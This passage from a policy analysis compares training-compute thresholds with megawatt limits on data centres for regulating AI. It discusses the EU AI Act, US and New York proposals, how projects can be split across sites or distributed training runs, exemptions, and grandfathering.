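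The last option is to let a regulator change the number. Heim and Koessler would have it check at least every couple of months whether an update is needed. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, with a permanent expert body watching developments in between. They would set each threshold to allow for about a doubling in the size of the largest training runs over the next six months, since those runs grow four- to fivefold a year. They would also publish a likely range for future thresholds, because a training run takes two to six months and its developer needs to know which rules will apply when it ends.

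### The European threshold

The AI Act gives the European Commission this power. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which Parliament or the member states can block. The article lists two kinds of progress that might justify a change, "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reflects a misunderstanding, because hardware efficiency does not change what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do. Hardware efficiency would make more sense as a reason to amend a megawatt limit.

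The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model above a certain capability. But the European Commission has described the aim as continuing "to single out the most advanced models", which is a reason to raise the threshold as the leading models grow. The Commission has also said it could add further thresholds.

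In July 2025, before the rules applied, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Some experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

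In October the Commission published the study by Erben and colleagues, which recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would stretch the staff available to evaluate them. The Commission then included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

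By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and observers expected tens more models to cross the line within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In July the EU amended the AI Act by an ordinary law. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists delays for high-risk systems and simpler paperwork for small companies, but nothing about training compute. The Act's text as of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*). Enforcement began on 2 August with that number, and no delegated act seems to have changed it since.

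The Commission's hesitation takes up staff time. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 165 models were above the threshold by the end of 2028, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, there would be between four and five models for each member of a unit that size, though not all would be on the European market.

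Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help for a while. In the same forecast, it roughly halves the number of models covered, from 165 to 81. But if the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they grow tenfold in about 18 months. The Commission, whose review has already lasted almost that long, would soon have to consider another increase.

A higher threshold would also let more capable models escape the presumption of systemic risk. Three years have passed since negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. At the illustrative rate of a = 3, a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP today would match one trained with about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP using the methods of that time, more than five times Grok 4's raw total. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, so a mistake in the threshold is less serious than it would be in a ban. But the same small office would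 have to decide on each model separately.

Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability more directly, by combining a model's scores on several benchmarks and comparing the result with that of a reference model the regulator chooses. This would capture algorithmic progress without requiring an estimate of *a*, but the regulator would have to replace the benchmarks as models mastered them. The method could usefully accompany a compute threshold in a law like the AI Act, but it would not help with a ban because it can only test finished models.

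### Which limit needs less upkeep

How often a ban's limit must be revised depends mainly on how long it takes to become much too loose. Suppose a legislature tolerates a tenfold rise in effective compute before it acts. With a = 3 and h = 1.4, it would have to revise a training-compute limit after 25 months and a megawatt limit after 19. The training-compute limit lasts six months longer, a small advantage when an amendment may take a year to pass.

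The training-compute limit's advantage grows if algorithms improve slowly. With *a* = 1.5 and the same *h*, the training-compute limit lasts 5.7 years and the megawatt limit lasts 3.1. The choice between them therefore depends on *a* as well as *h*, even though *a* loosens both. Ablation studies at several model sizes would be the most useful evidence here, since they could also show whether a low limit lasts longer than a high one.

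Evidence on *h* would be easier to collect. A regulator could ask the owner of each new site for its power capacity and the number and type of its chips, then track compute per megawatt from year to year. If that figure rose by only about 14% a year, as in the 16-bit comparison, the raw compute possible under a megawatt limit would take more than five years to double. At 70% a year, it would take about 16 months.

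For a filter like the AI Act's, the number of models it covers matters more, and a training-compute threshold may need to be raised often even if it tracks capability well. The Commission can judge how often better than outsiders can, because its AI Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If the Commission published the number of notifications each year, without naming the models, outsiders could check the forecasts.

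## Splitting a project across sites or training runs

Even an up-to-date limit does little if a developer can divide a project into parts that each fall below it. Laws address this with aggregation rules, which specify when several buildings, sites or training runs count as one. A megawatt limit depends heavily on its aggregation rule, because the law has to define where one data centre ends and the next begins. A training run's total FLOP is the same wherever the chips are, so a training-compute limit needs someone who can see that total and has a duty to report it.

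### Three 18 MW sites in one county

Suppose a developer wants 54 MW and builds three sites of 18 MW each, all below the 20 MW threshold in S. 4214. The bill also covers AI use "at scale" at any size, so splitting the project only helps the developer avoid the 20 MW threshold.

The U.S. Senate text counts buildings and equipment together if they stand on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and if one entity or several under common control own or operate them.

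If one company owns all three sites and they are next to each other, they are plainly one 54 MW data centre. If they are ten miles apart, the answer depends on the phrase "otherwise connected", which the bill doesn't define. An ordinary internet connection can't be enough, because then all of Amazon's data centres in the country would count as one. A dedicated fibre link is harder to classify. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, which suggests that "otherwise connected" means a physical link between the properties, such as a private road or a shared substation.

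Air pollution law is a close comparison. Under the US Clean Air Act, regulators treat several polluting facilities as one source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties and are under common control. In *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012), a company owned a gas plant and about 100 wells, connected by pipelines and spread over roughly 43 square miles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered them adjacent because they worked together. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that "adjacent" refers to physical distance.

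By that reasoning, fibre would not make two data centres adjacent. But S. 4214 adds the words "otherwise connected", which the air rules lack, and a court would have to give them some meaning. A dedicated link that lets the sites work as one machine would therefore probably count as a connection, though an owner could reasonably argue otherwise.

Companies already sell such links. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two data centres 83 km apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. It runs over 12 strands of dark fibre, which is cable that a customer leases and operates with its own equipment. An owner who has advertised the sites as a single cluster would find it hard to deny that they are connected.

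Suppose three unrelated landlords own the sites and one AI company rents all of them. The bill's list of equipment includes server racks, so if the tenant runs its own racks, it operates equipment at all three sites. Even if only the racks count, they draw about 43 MW at a PUE of 1.25, well over the threshold. But if each landlord owns and runs the chips and sells the tenant computing time, no single entity owns or operates all three sites. The bill would then treat them as separate data centres, even if a fibre link connected them. Its clause on "multi-occupant" facilities doesn't change this, because it deals with many tenants sharing one site.

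Companies already divide the roles of securing a site and using it for ordinary commercial reasons. *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a campus where NVIDIA and the developer SB Energy are securing the land, power and buildings for OpenAI, the tenant. The campus's first 4.25 GW would exceed any limit discussed here, but companies could use the same arrangement for 18 MW sites.

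A drafter could close the gap by also adding together all the capacity that one customer uses, whoever owns it. The law could count only that customer's share of each building, to avoid covering every landlord with a large tenant. Adding up capacity by customer would suit a sponsor who wants to restrain AI. A sponsor worried about the grid would do better to add together sites that share a substation or transmission line, even if their owners and customers are unrelated.

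Limits on installed capacity also need to account for projects split across sites. Biden's order counted only chips in a single data centre. In 8-bit arithmetic, an 18 MW site of Rubin chips reaches about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, below the order's limit of 10^20, but three such sites together reach more than twice the limit. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same speed thresholds but did not require the chips to be in a single data centre.

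### On-site generators and construction in phases

An owner can also divide a project's electricity between the grid and on-site generators. Suppose a 54 MW site takes 18 MW from the utility and generates the rest with gas turbines. A test based on the size of the grid connection would count 18 MW. S. 4214 uses the "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" and doesn't mention the grid, so it would count 54 MW. Florida's test is based on the load a utility's customer expects, so on-site turbines could probably bring a site below the threshold.

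Leaving out on-site power is partly reasonable in a limit meant to protect the grid, although turbines add to local pollution and noise, but it is a serious gap in a limit on AI. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the first stages of xAI's Colossus and Meta's Orion ran on hundreds of megawatts of off-grid power. The law should also state that backup generators don't add to a site's capacity, since they replace grid power rather than supplement it.

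Building in phases divides a project over time. The next table compares the three ways of measuring a site.

| Test | 54 MW site that makes 36 MW itself | Site planned for 54 MW, with the first 18 MW open |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 54 MW | 18 MW |
| Rated capacity | 54 MW | 18 MW, or more if the owner has already installed equipment for later phases |
| Grid connection | 18 MW | Whatever the owner has requested so far |

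Under S. 4214, an owner who builds in phases could probably exempt only the first 18 MW, because the second phase would count as building a 36 MW data centre. A rule that exempted each new building below 20 MW would be much weaker, because an owner could keep adding exempt buildings. The EPA has a similar problem with factories that expand in small steps. It counts changes as one project if they are substantially related, and presumes that changes three or more years apart are not. A data centre law could do the same by counting everything an owner plans or adds within a few years.

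### How distant sites train one model

The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of training data. It then calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to adjust each parameter. The sites exchange and average their gradients, update their copies and start the next batch.

Splitting a training run across distant sites adds delay and requires enough bandwidth to exchange gradients between them. Epoch AI estimated both for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites of 300–800 MW, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Light would take 24 milliseconds to travel that distance through fibre, much less than the roughly five seconds of computing per batch. Bandwidth is the harder requirement because the model would have 72 trillion parameters. Exchanging its gradients in about a fifth of a second would take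 a link of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most 5% to the training time.

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a second method, DiLoCo, that needs far less bandwidth. Each site trains alone for many steps and then shares only the net change in its parameters. Sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). But the loss grows with the number of separate groups of chips. With eight groups, a developer needs about 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result as with one.

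Google's latest version lets sites keep training without waiting for slow or broken ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, against 198 for ordinary data parallelism. In separate tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, slightly lower than the 64.4% for ordinary data parallelism.

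MIRI's draft treaty counts chips together if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, and the Commerce Department's proposal did so above 300. Google's links would have fallen below both thresholds. The treaty also counts chips that are networked to share work, so it would cover Google's chips at any connection speed. Larger models need more bandwidth, but an aggregation rule based on bandwidth alone would reward developers for improving methods like DiLoCo.

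### Linked campuses and volunteer networks

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates distant sites, from decentralised training by many parties. The distinction is useful because the two differ enormously in scale.

Large companies already do distributed training. Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites, and OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5 (Lockwood's *Multicluster training*). Microsoft has built campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same jobs (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). It laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network, and said it spread out because of the availability of land and power (Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*). That announcement names no model trained across both campuses, and it predates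 the Wisconsin site's completion in June 2026 (ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026)).

Volunteer networks are much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run with open participation. At least 70 people or groups took part, about 17 at a time, and the chips spent about 94.5% of their time computing despite ordinary internet links. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. *Agora* (2026) describes a run that used mostly consumer graphics cards and got 63% of the efficiency of a centralised run on H100s.

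| Run | Participants | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 nodes | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | About 17 at a time | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B, the Agora run (2026) | 330 nodes over 40 days | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Grok 4 (2025), for comparison | One company | Not published | 5 × 10^26 |

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute and a twentieth of the European threshold. However, Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in volunteer runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that pace, a volunteer run would pass the fixed thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in spring 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will catch up with the leading companies this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

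### Does decentralised training defeat compute thresholds?

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a Hyperdimensional essay that AI policy writer Dean Ball wrote soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that developers might evade compute thresholds by splitting a training run across sites. Ball already doubted that the thresholds would last. His example is a rule that makes data centres check the identity of any customer who rents enough computing for a very large model. A customer could divide the run among three or four facilities, or many more, and stay below the limit at each one. Ball expected decentralised training to improve because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from it.

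He cautioned that it might never work at the largest scale, and he didn't know whether developers could divide a run among different owners or different types of chip. They now can, at least for smaller models. Dozens of independent participants trained Covenant-72B, and Google mixed two generations of its own chips. Google also has a reason unrelated to regulation for pursuing the technique, since it reduces the work lost to hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) found that, in simulations with 2.4 million chips, hardware failures cut useful work to 40% in a single synchronised group, but only to 86% when 16 groups ran independently.

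The usual reply is that training a leading model still takes enormous sites, which governments can easily find. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that multi-gigawatt data centres are hard to hide. The evidence supports this for now, since the smallest site in Epoch AI's imagined network has 300 MW and companies still prefer one large campus where they can get the power. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). But developers are choosing large sites while no law forbids them, so their choices are weak evidence of what they would do under a 20 MW ban.

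Ball's example also works only against rules that count the computing at each facility. California, New York and the EU put the duty on the developer, who knows the total. If a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three cloud companies, each company sees only 4 × 10^25, which makes a violation harder to detect. But the developer has still trained a model above California's threshold and must still comply with the law.

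*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this kind of splitting to "structuring" in financial crime. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up deposits to avoid the report. A compute law could likewise make it an offence to divide a run among suppliers to escape their checks.

Volunteer networks are a harder case, because it may be unclear who the developer is. In the Agora run, no participant held the complete model. A law could assign the duty to whoever starts or coordinates the run, but that person might live in another country. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, as MIRI's draft does, or lowering the limit on their size. Each Covenant participant needed eight B200 chips, which would already exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A memory cap would be less effective against Agora's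 method, because each participant stores only part of the model.

A developer can also split the model itself. Harned describes merging, which combines parts of several trained models into one, and a system in which six open models answered together and beat GPT-4o on a benchmark. If a developer merges three models of 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, the result exceeds a 10^26 FLOP limit only if the law counts the compute used to train all three. This makes sense when one company trained all three for that purpose, but it would be harsh on a hobbyist who merged three models downloaded for free.

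### The cost of staying below 20 or 50 MW

For a megawatt limit, the most important unknown is how much extra compute a leading developer would need if every site had to stay below the threshold. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.5-fold penalty at eight nodes to about sixfold at 10,000, which implies

compute penalty ≈ (number of sites)^0.195

If a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's training compute, has to finish in 90 days on Rubin chips, the penalty for splitting it across sites raises the number of sites needed. The extra sites then raise the penalty further.

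| Largest site allowed | Sites needed with no penalty | Sites needed with the penalty | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 20 | 42 | 2.1 times |
| 50 MW | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |

A doubling is expensive, but algorithmic progress at a = 3 would offset it in under eight months. Later runs would need many more sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, or 200 to 800 sites of 20 MW each before any penalty.

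Dedicated fibre could greatly reduce the overhead of splitting a training run. A 20 MW site in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design would hold about 100 racks, whose network ports could carry only a quarter of the planned traffic. Each exchange of gradients would therefore take about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2, adding roughly 17% to the training time. The true figure would be higher, because the racks also need ports to communicate with each other. For 50 MW sites, the same calculation gives about 7%. By comparison, a run split among 500 sites of 20 MW using DiLoCo would need about 3.4 times the compute.

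Both figures are extrapolations. The best test would be to train a large model at a single site, then train it again across 20 to 40 small sites, once with dedicated fibre and once with ordinary links, and compare the compute needed to reach the same loss. Google's published run across four regions is far too small to settle the question. If the compute penalty with fibre is below 20%, a 20 MW limit would barely slow a leading developer unless the law counted fibre-linked sites as one. If the penalty is closer to threefold, the limit would slow training considerably even with a weak rule for counting linked sites together.

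## Exemptions for hospitals, government, research and business cloud services

Developers can avoid a megawatt limit by splitting a project or by finding an exemption. After New York paused permits for data centres of 50 MW or more, Davis Polk told clients to consider whether they could shrink a project below the threshold or fit it into one of the order's exclusions (*New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026).

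A megawatt limit applies to electricity used for any computing, not just AI, so it also covers hospital groups that store scans, universities that run simulations and weather services that run forecasts. Legislators who want to exempt these users have to name them in the law and decide who qualifies.

A training-compute limit automatically leaves out most of these organizations and services. A hospital that uses AI to read scans normally buys a finished model, or adapts one with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Almost no hospital would have a reason to spend about $70 million on a 10^26 FLOP training run.

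This advantage disappears if the limit is very low. At the same prices, a run at the 10^23 threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models costs about $70,000, which many biomedical research groups could afford. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval above 10^22, or about $7,000. A rule that strict would need a research exemption or a quick approval process.

### The exclusions in New York's order

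Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) quotes the definition in Executive Order 62, which counts facilities on contiguous sites together. They must be able to consume 50 MW, must have backup power, specialised cooling or cybersecurity systems, and must provide "data storage, cloud computing, and/or content delivery" to customers or for the owner's own operations.

The order excludes facilities "primarily used" for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. According to Davis Polk, research includes quantum computing and biomedical research. Trinity Consultants' *New York Pauses NYSDEC Permitting with First Moratorium for Large Data Centers* (2026) adds that education includes accredited New York universities engaged in academic research, and the Empire AI consortium. The exemption therefore covers the state-owned AI research computing centre at the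 University at Buffalo, which the consortium, a nonprofit corporation, builds and manages under a law reproduced in the New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024).

The order covers ordinary cloud computing, which its definition names. It exempts neither a company that rents servers to shops and banks nor a bank that builds a 50 MW data centre for its own use.

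Government facilities have no general exclusion either. Trinity Consultants, Davis Polk and the government technology news site MeriTalk SLG all list the exclusions, and none mentions one for public agencies. A public hospital or university qualifies because of how it uses the site. A tax department would have to wait, as a company would. Even federal sites generally need state air permits, because the Clean Air Act requires federal agencies to follow state air rules, though the president can grant exceptions. Few agencies need 50 MW for office computing, so the lack of an exclusion may rarely matter.

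### Narrower exclusions in A11560, and none in S. 4214

The bill awaiting Hochul's signature exempts far fewer users. The New York State Assembly text exempts only facilities that a "public research institution" owns, operates or controls and uses for research. DLA Piper writes that the bill and the order both exclude manufacturing, research, education and medical care, but the bill has no exclusion for hospitals, schools or government. Its list of uses does omit the manufacturing of computing infrastructure. A hospital group planning a 30 MW data centre would have to wait for the one-year halt on permits to end. A private university such as Columbia might have to wait too, because the bill doesn't define "public research institution".

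Hochul may still negotiate changes to these terms or reject the bill. In *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, Hodgson Russ expected a veto by the end of the year.

The Sanders bill, S. 4214, has no exemptions. It counts any site above 20 MW with liquid-cooled servers as an AI data centre, including sites that belong to hospitals, universities or federal agencies. The Department of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every covered site, including its own. Its Aurora supercomputer in Illinois, for example, is liquid-cooled and draws nearly 39 MW. The department would also have to certify in each report that the site had received no federal, state or local subsidies, which would hardly be possible for a national laboratory or a public hospital.

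The U.S. Senate bill also defines an AI data centre as "all the buildings, equipment, structures" on a site that meet its tests. Under a literal reading, a whole university campus with a peak load of 25 MW and one liquid-cooled research cluster might qualify, and the university then couldn't build a dormitory. A court would probably reject that reading, because a dormitory isn't equipped to power server racks, but the drafters could easily rule it out in the text. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S4402*, which has a 25 MW threshold, covers only a facility that "primarily stores, manages, and processes digital data". This excludes the campus but would still cover a hospital group's separate data centre.

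### Three ways to write an exemption

A drafter can exempt facilities by who operates them, by what they mainly do or by what hardware they contain. An exemption by operator might read:

> This Act does not apply to a data centre that a licensed hospital, an accredited university or a public agency owns and operates.

An official can check this against public registers in minutes. But the wording doesn't restrict what happens inside the building. An AI company could sell its site to a university, pay the university to operate it and rent all the computing back. A hospital that rents its computing from a cloud company would get no benefit.

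A11560 reduces the first problem by also requiring research use. However, its exemption covers a facility that a public institution owns, operates "or otherwise" controls, and it defines control to include control by contract. An AI company could therefore own a site, hire a public university to run it and claim the exemption, as long as the work there was research.

An exemption by main use might read:

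> This Act does not apply to a data centre if medical care, education or academic research accounts for at least 80% of its electricity use in every calendar year.

The 80% figure has a precedent in New York. A provision in Justia's *2019 New York Laws* (2019) treats a business as "primarily engaged" in clean-energy research, development or manufacturing if at least 80% of its property in the state serves those purposes. The published summaries of Executive Order 62 give no percentage for "primarily used". In ordinary English it means more than half, but it is unclear what that share would be a share of.

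A 60 MW site might hold both a research cluster and ordinary commercial servers. The cluster's dense racks would take up little room, and its academic users would pay low prices.

| Measure | Research share | Mainly research at 50%? | Mainly research at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 60% | Yes | No |
| Floor space | 30% | No | No |
| Revenue | 10% | No | No |

Electricity is the natural measure for a law that protects the grid. Floor space is easier to check, because it appears on the building plans, but it understates the amount of AI hardware when the equipment is densely packed. Revenue is the worst of the three, because an owner with several companies can set the prices those companies charge each other.

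Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a permit office has to judge a building's use before the building exists. Kosek and Lee (2026) explain in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the state can ask applicants to declare in writing whether a project involves a data centre before it accepts an application as complete, but applicants can only declare what they intend. If New York's pause ends in mid-2027, a site that gets a permit this winter as a research facility will probably open after that, so nobody will see how its owner uses it while the exclusion still matters.

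The state could write the promised use into the permit and require yearly electricity figures for each type of work. It would also need a penalty it was willing to impose. Closing a site whose medical use had fallen from 85% to 60% would cut off the hospitals that still relied on it, so a fine or a higher electricity rate would be a more credible penalty.

An exemption by hardware avoids questions about purpose:

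> This Act does not apply to a data centre whose chips have a combined peak speed below 10^18 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic.

The exemption limit is equivalent to about 500 H100s, which would take nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The exemption would cover most hospitals and every site that only stores files. But a single rack of Rubin chips exceeds the limit, so a hospital that bought one for genetics research would lose its exemption. A limit ten times higher would allow seven such racks, which could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

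The hardware method suits a sponsor who wants to restrain AI. The rack and cooling tests in S. 4214 are a crude version of this method, and they also cover the hospital group. A sponsor worried about the grid would do better with an exemption based on main use, though every exempt megawatt would still need power lines and generation.

### A site built only for AI research

An AI company might be able to use New York's research exclusion. Galaxy Research called the exclusion's wording, "primarily used for research", "squishy". It gave the example of a leading developer building a site that serves no customers and works only on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Galaxy Research's parent company owns data centres and would gain from a generous reading, but the example is realistic.

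The company would have a decent argument. The summaries of the order don't describe the research exclusion as limited to nonprofits, and the same list includes manufacturing, which is nearly always commercial. Companies also do much quantum computing research. Hodgson Russ describes research as "defined broadly". An official could reply that Hochul meant to pause large new loads while the state studied them, and that a 300 MW laboratory is one, whatever its purpose. But that reasoning would also apply to a 300 MW university site, which the order plainly excludes.

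A company that uses the site to develop its next product is a harder case. Much of the work at a training site is trial runs, which a company could honestly describe as research. On the earlier assumptions, 300 MW of Rubin chips could match Grok 4's training compute in about 12 days. If product development counts as research, the exclusion exempts the sites that a law on AI would most need to cover, while a cloud site for shops and banks has to wait.

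A11560 would stop the company unless it found a public research institution to own, operate or control the site. A drafter who wanted to keep the order's broader exclusion could add a training-compute limit to it:

> "Research" does not include training an AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

This would separate nearly all university laboratories from the leading AI companies. The clause should count only the compute used at the site. California's and New York's AI laws add the compute from the original training run to the compute used for any later changes. Under that method, a laboratory that slightly adjusted an existing large model to study its safety would lose the exemption. Even with the narrower count, the state could enforce the clause only after the site opened, so the clause would have to be a lasting condition of the permit.

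### Cloud sites with many customers

The medical exclusion probably helps few hospitals. Hardly any hospital group needs 50 MW for its own computing. Many hospitals rent servers from a cloud company or buy software from a firm that rents them, so their computing takes place in buildings they share with other customers.

At a 100 MW cloud site, hospitals might use 20 MW, shops and banks 50 MW and an AI developer 30 MW. New York's order would cover the whole site, including the hospitals' share, because the site isn't primarily medical. Phillips Lytle's *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes the exclusion as applying to data centres that "support" medical care, research, education or manufacturing. Under that wording, a single hospital customer might exempt the whole site. The other firms' summaries use "primarily", so "support" is probably a loose paraphrase, but a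 drafter who copied it into a law would exempt almost every large cloud company.

Now suppose hospitals reserve 55 MW, which makes the site mainly medical when it opens. Two years later, one hospital group moves 30 MW of its work elsewhere and the AI developer takes over the space. Medical use falls to 25% without any new construction or permit application.

Cloud companies can also move work between servers from hour to hour, and they often don't know what their customers are computing. They do know whom they bill, so a regulator could sort customers by industry, but this would misclassify some of them. For example, a firm that runs patient records for 100 hospitals would count as a software company, and a hospital that trained AI models for sale would still count as a hospital.

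S. 4214 counts a "multi-occupant facility" as a whole, which avoids sorting its occupants. This is easier to administer, but it stops new capacity for a hospital as well as for an AI developer in the same facility.

A compromise is to subtract the exempt customers' share before measuring the site:

> A site's power capacity does not include capacity that an exempt organisation has reserved for its own use for at least ten years.

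With 55 MW reserved for hospitals, the 100 MW site would count as 45 MW and fall below New York's threshold, though the grid would still have to supply 100 MW. A ten-year reservation would deal with the problem of changing tenants if the law also barred hospitals from subletting. But few customers would sign a contract that long, and the most likely to sign are large hospital groups that could build their own data centers.

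A training-compute limit doesn't need any of this. If the AI developer exceeds 10^26 FLOP in its part of the building, the rule applies to that company and not to the hospital next door. This is a large advantage over a megawatt limit for shared sites.

### Exemptions from training-compute laws

Training-compute laws have exemptions too, but they mostly concern research and the military. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. "Sole" is much stricter than "primarily", so a company that trained a model for research and then sold access to it would lose the exclusion. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer can do a great deal internally before most of its duties begin.

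The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whoever does the work, including private contractors. A system that a company sells to both soldiers and the public is still subject to the Act.

California and New York treat universities differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) found no broad university exemption in California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act exempts Empire AI and accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The difference has little effect while universities can't afford training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A university that could afford one might face the full set of duties in California, because many large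 universities take in more than $500 million a year, the threshold for a large developer.

SB 53 has a partial exception for government because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A company that sells a frontier model to the Pentagon still has to publish its safety reports, but its plan for managing catastrophic risks doesn't have to cover harm from the Pentagon's lawful use of the model.

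### Does a government exemption defeat the purpose?

Exempting public agencies does little damage to a law about electricity bills, because they build few of the largest sites. The exemption is more serious in a law meant to prevent dangerous AI, because a model that could help someone design a weapon, or that might escape human control, is just as dangerous when a public agency trains it.

The best argument for exempting defence agencies is secrecy, but secrecy only justifies a different kind of oversight. California's and New York's laws rely heavily on published reports, and an agency can't publish the details of a classified system. A government could instead have a separate body with security clearance inspect the agency's models and receive its incident reports in private.

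A ban that exempted the government would replace several competing companies with one builder. Some supporters might accept this, since one closely guarded project could be easier to control than a commercial race. However, companies would have a strong reason to move their work under government contracts, and rival governments would have a reason to start their own projects. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction no matter who builds it, as MIRI does, should reject the exemption outright. The exemption is easier to defend if the main danger is criminals misusing publicly sold models, though the government would still have to prevent its own models from being stolen.

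### Three facilities under three rules

The table applies S. 4214, New York's order and a rule covering models above 10^26 FLOP to three hypothetical facilities. All are new sites in New York that need discretionary state permits. The supercomputer, which a government laboratory uses for climate research, and the cloud site both have liquid-cooled servers.

| Facility | S. 4214 | Executive Order 62 | 10^26 FLOP rule |
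|---|---|---|---|
| 30 MW hospital group's data centre with liquid-cooled servers | Covered | Not covered, because it is below 50 MW | Not covered unless the group trains a model that large |
| 60 MW government supercomputer | Covered | Probably exempt as research | Not covered unless the laboratory trains a model that large |
| 100 MW mixed cloud site | Covered | Covered | The site is not covered, but a customer that trains a model that large is |

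S. 4214 treats all three alike, although only the cloud site has an AI developer in it. The order doesn't cover the hospital group because its data centre is too small. At 55 MW, the group would need the medical exclusion and would have to show that medical care was the data centre's main use.

The supercomputer's position is the least certain. If the government used it mainly to process tax records, the research exclusion would no longer apply and the order would cover it. It could also reach the FLOP rule's threshold fairly easily, since a site of that size full of H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three months. If the laboratory trained a model with that much compute, a federal law could require it to comply, but a state generally can't regulate a federal laboratory's own work without permission from Congress.

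## How existing and half-built projects are treated

When a new limit takes effect, some data centres are already running, others are half built and many more are only planned. Lawmakers usually exempt some of these projects, a practice called grandfathering. To qualify, a project must have reached a certain stage by a cut-off date.

The earliest workable cut-off is the date a developer files an application. This protects developers who have paid for a design, but it also protects speculators, because an application costs very little compared with a data centre. If New York had exempted every project that had asked to connect to the grid, it would have exempted projects totalling nearly 12 gigawatts. An earlier New York law on bitcoin mining exempted one mine because its owner had already applied.

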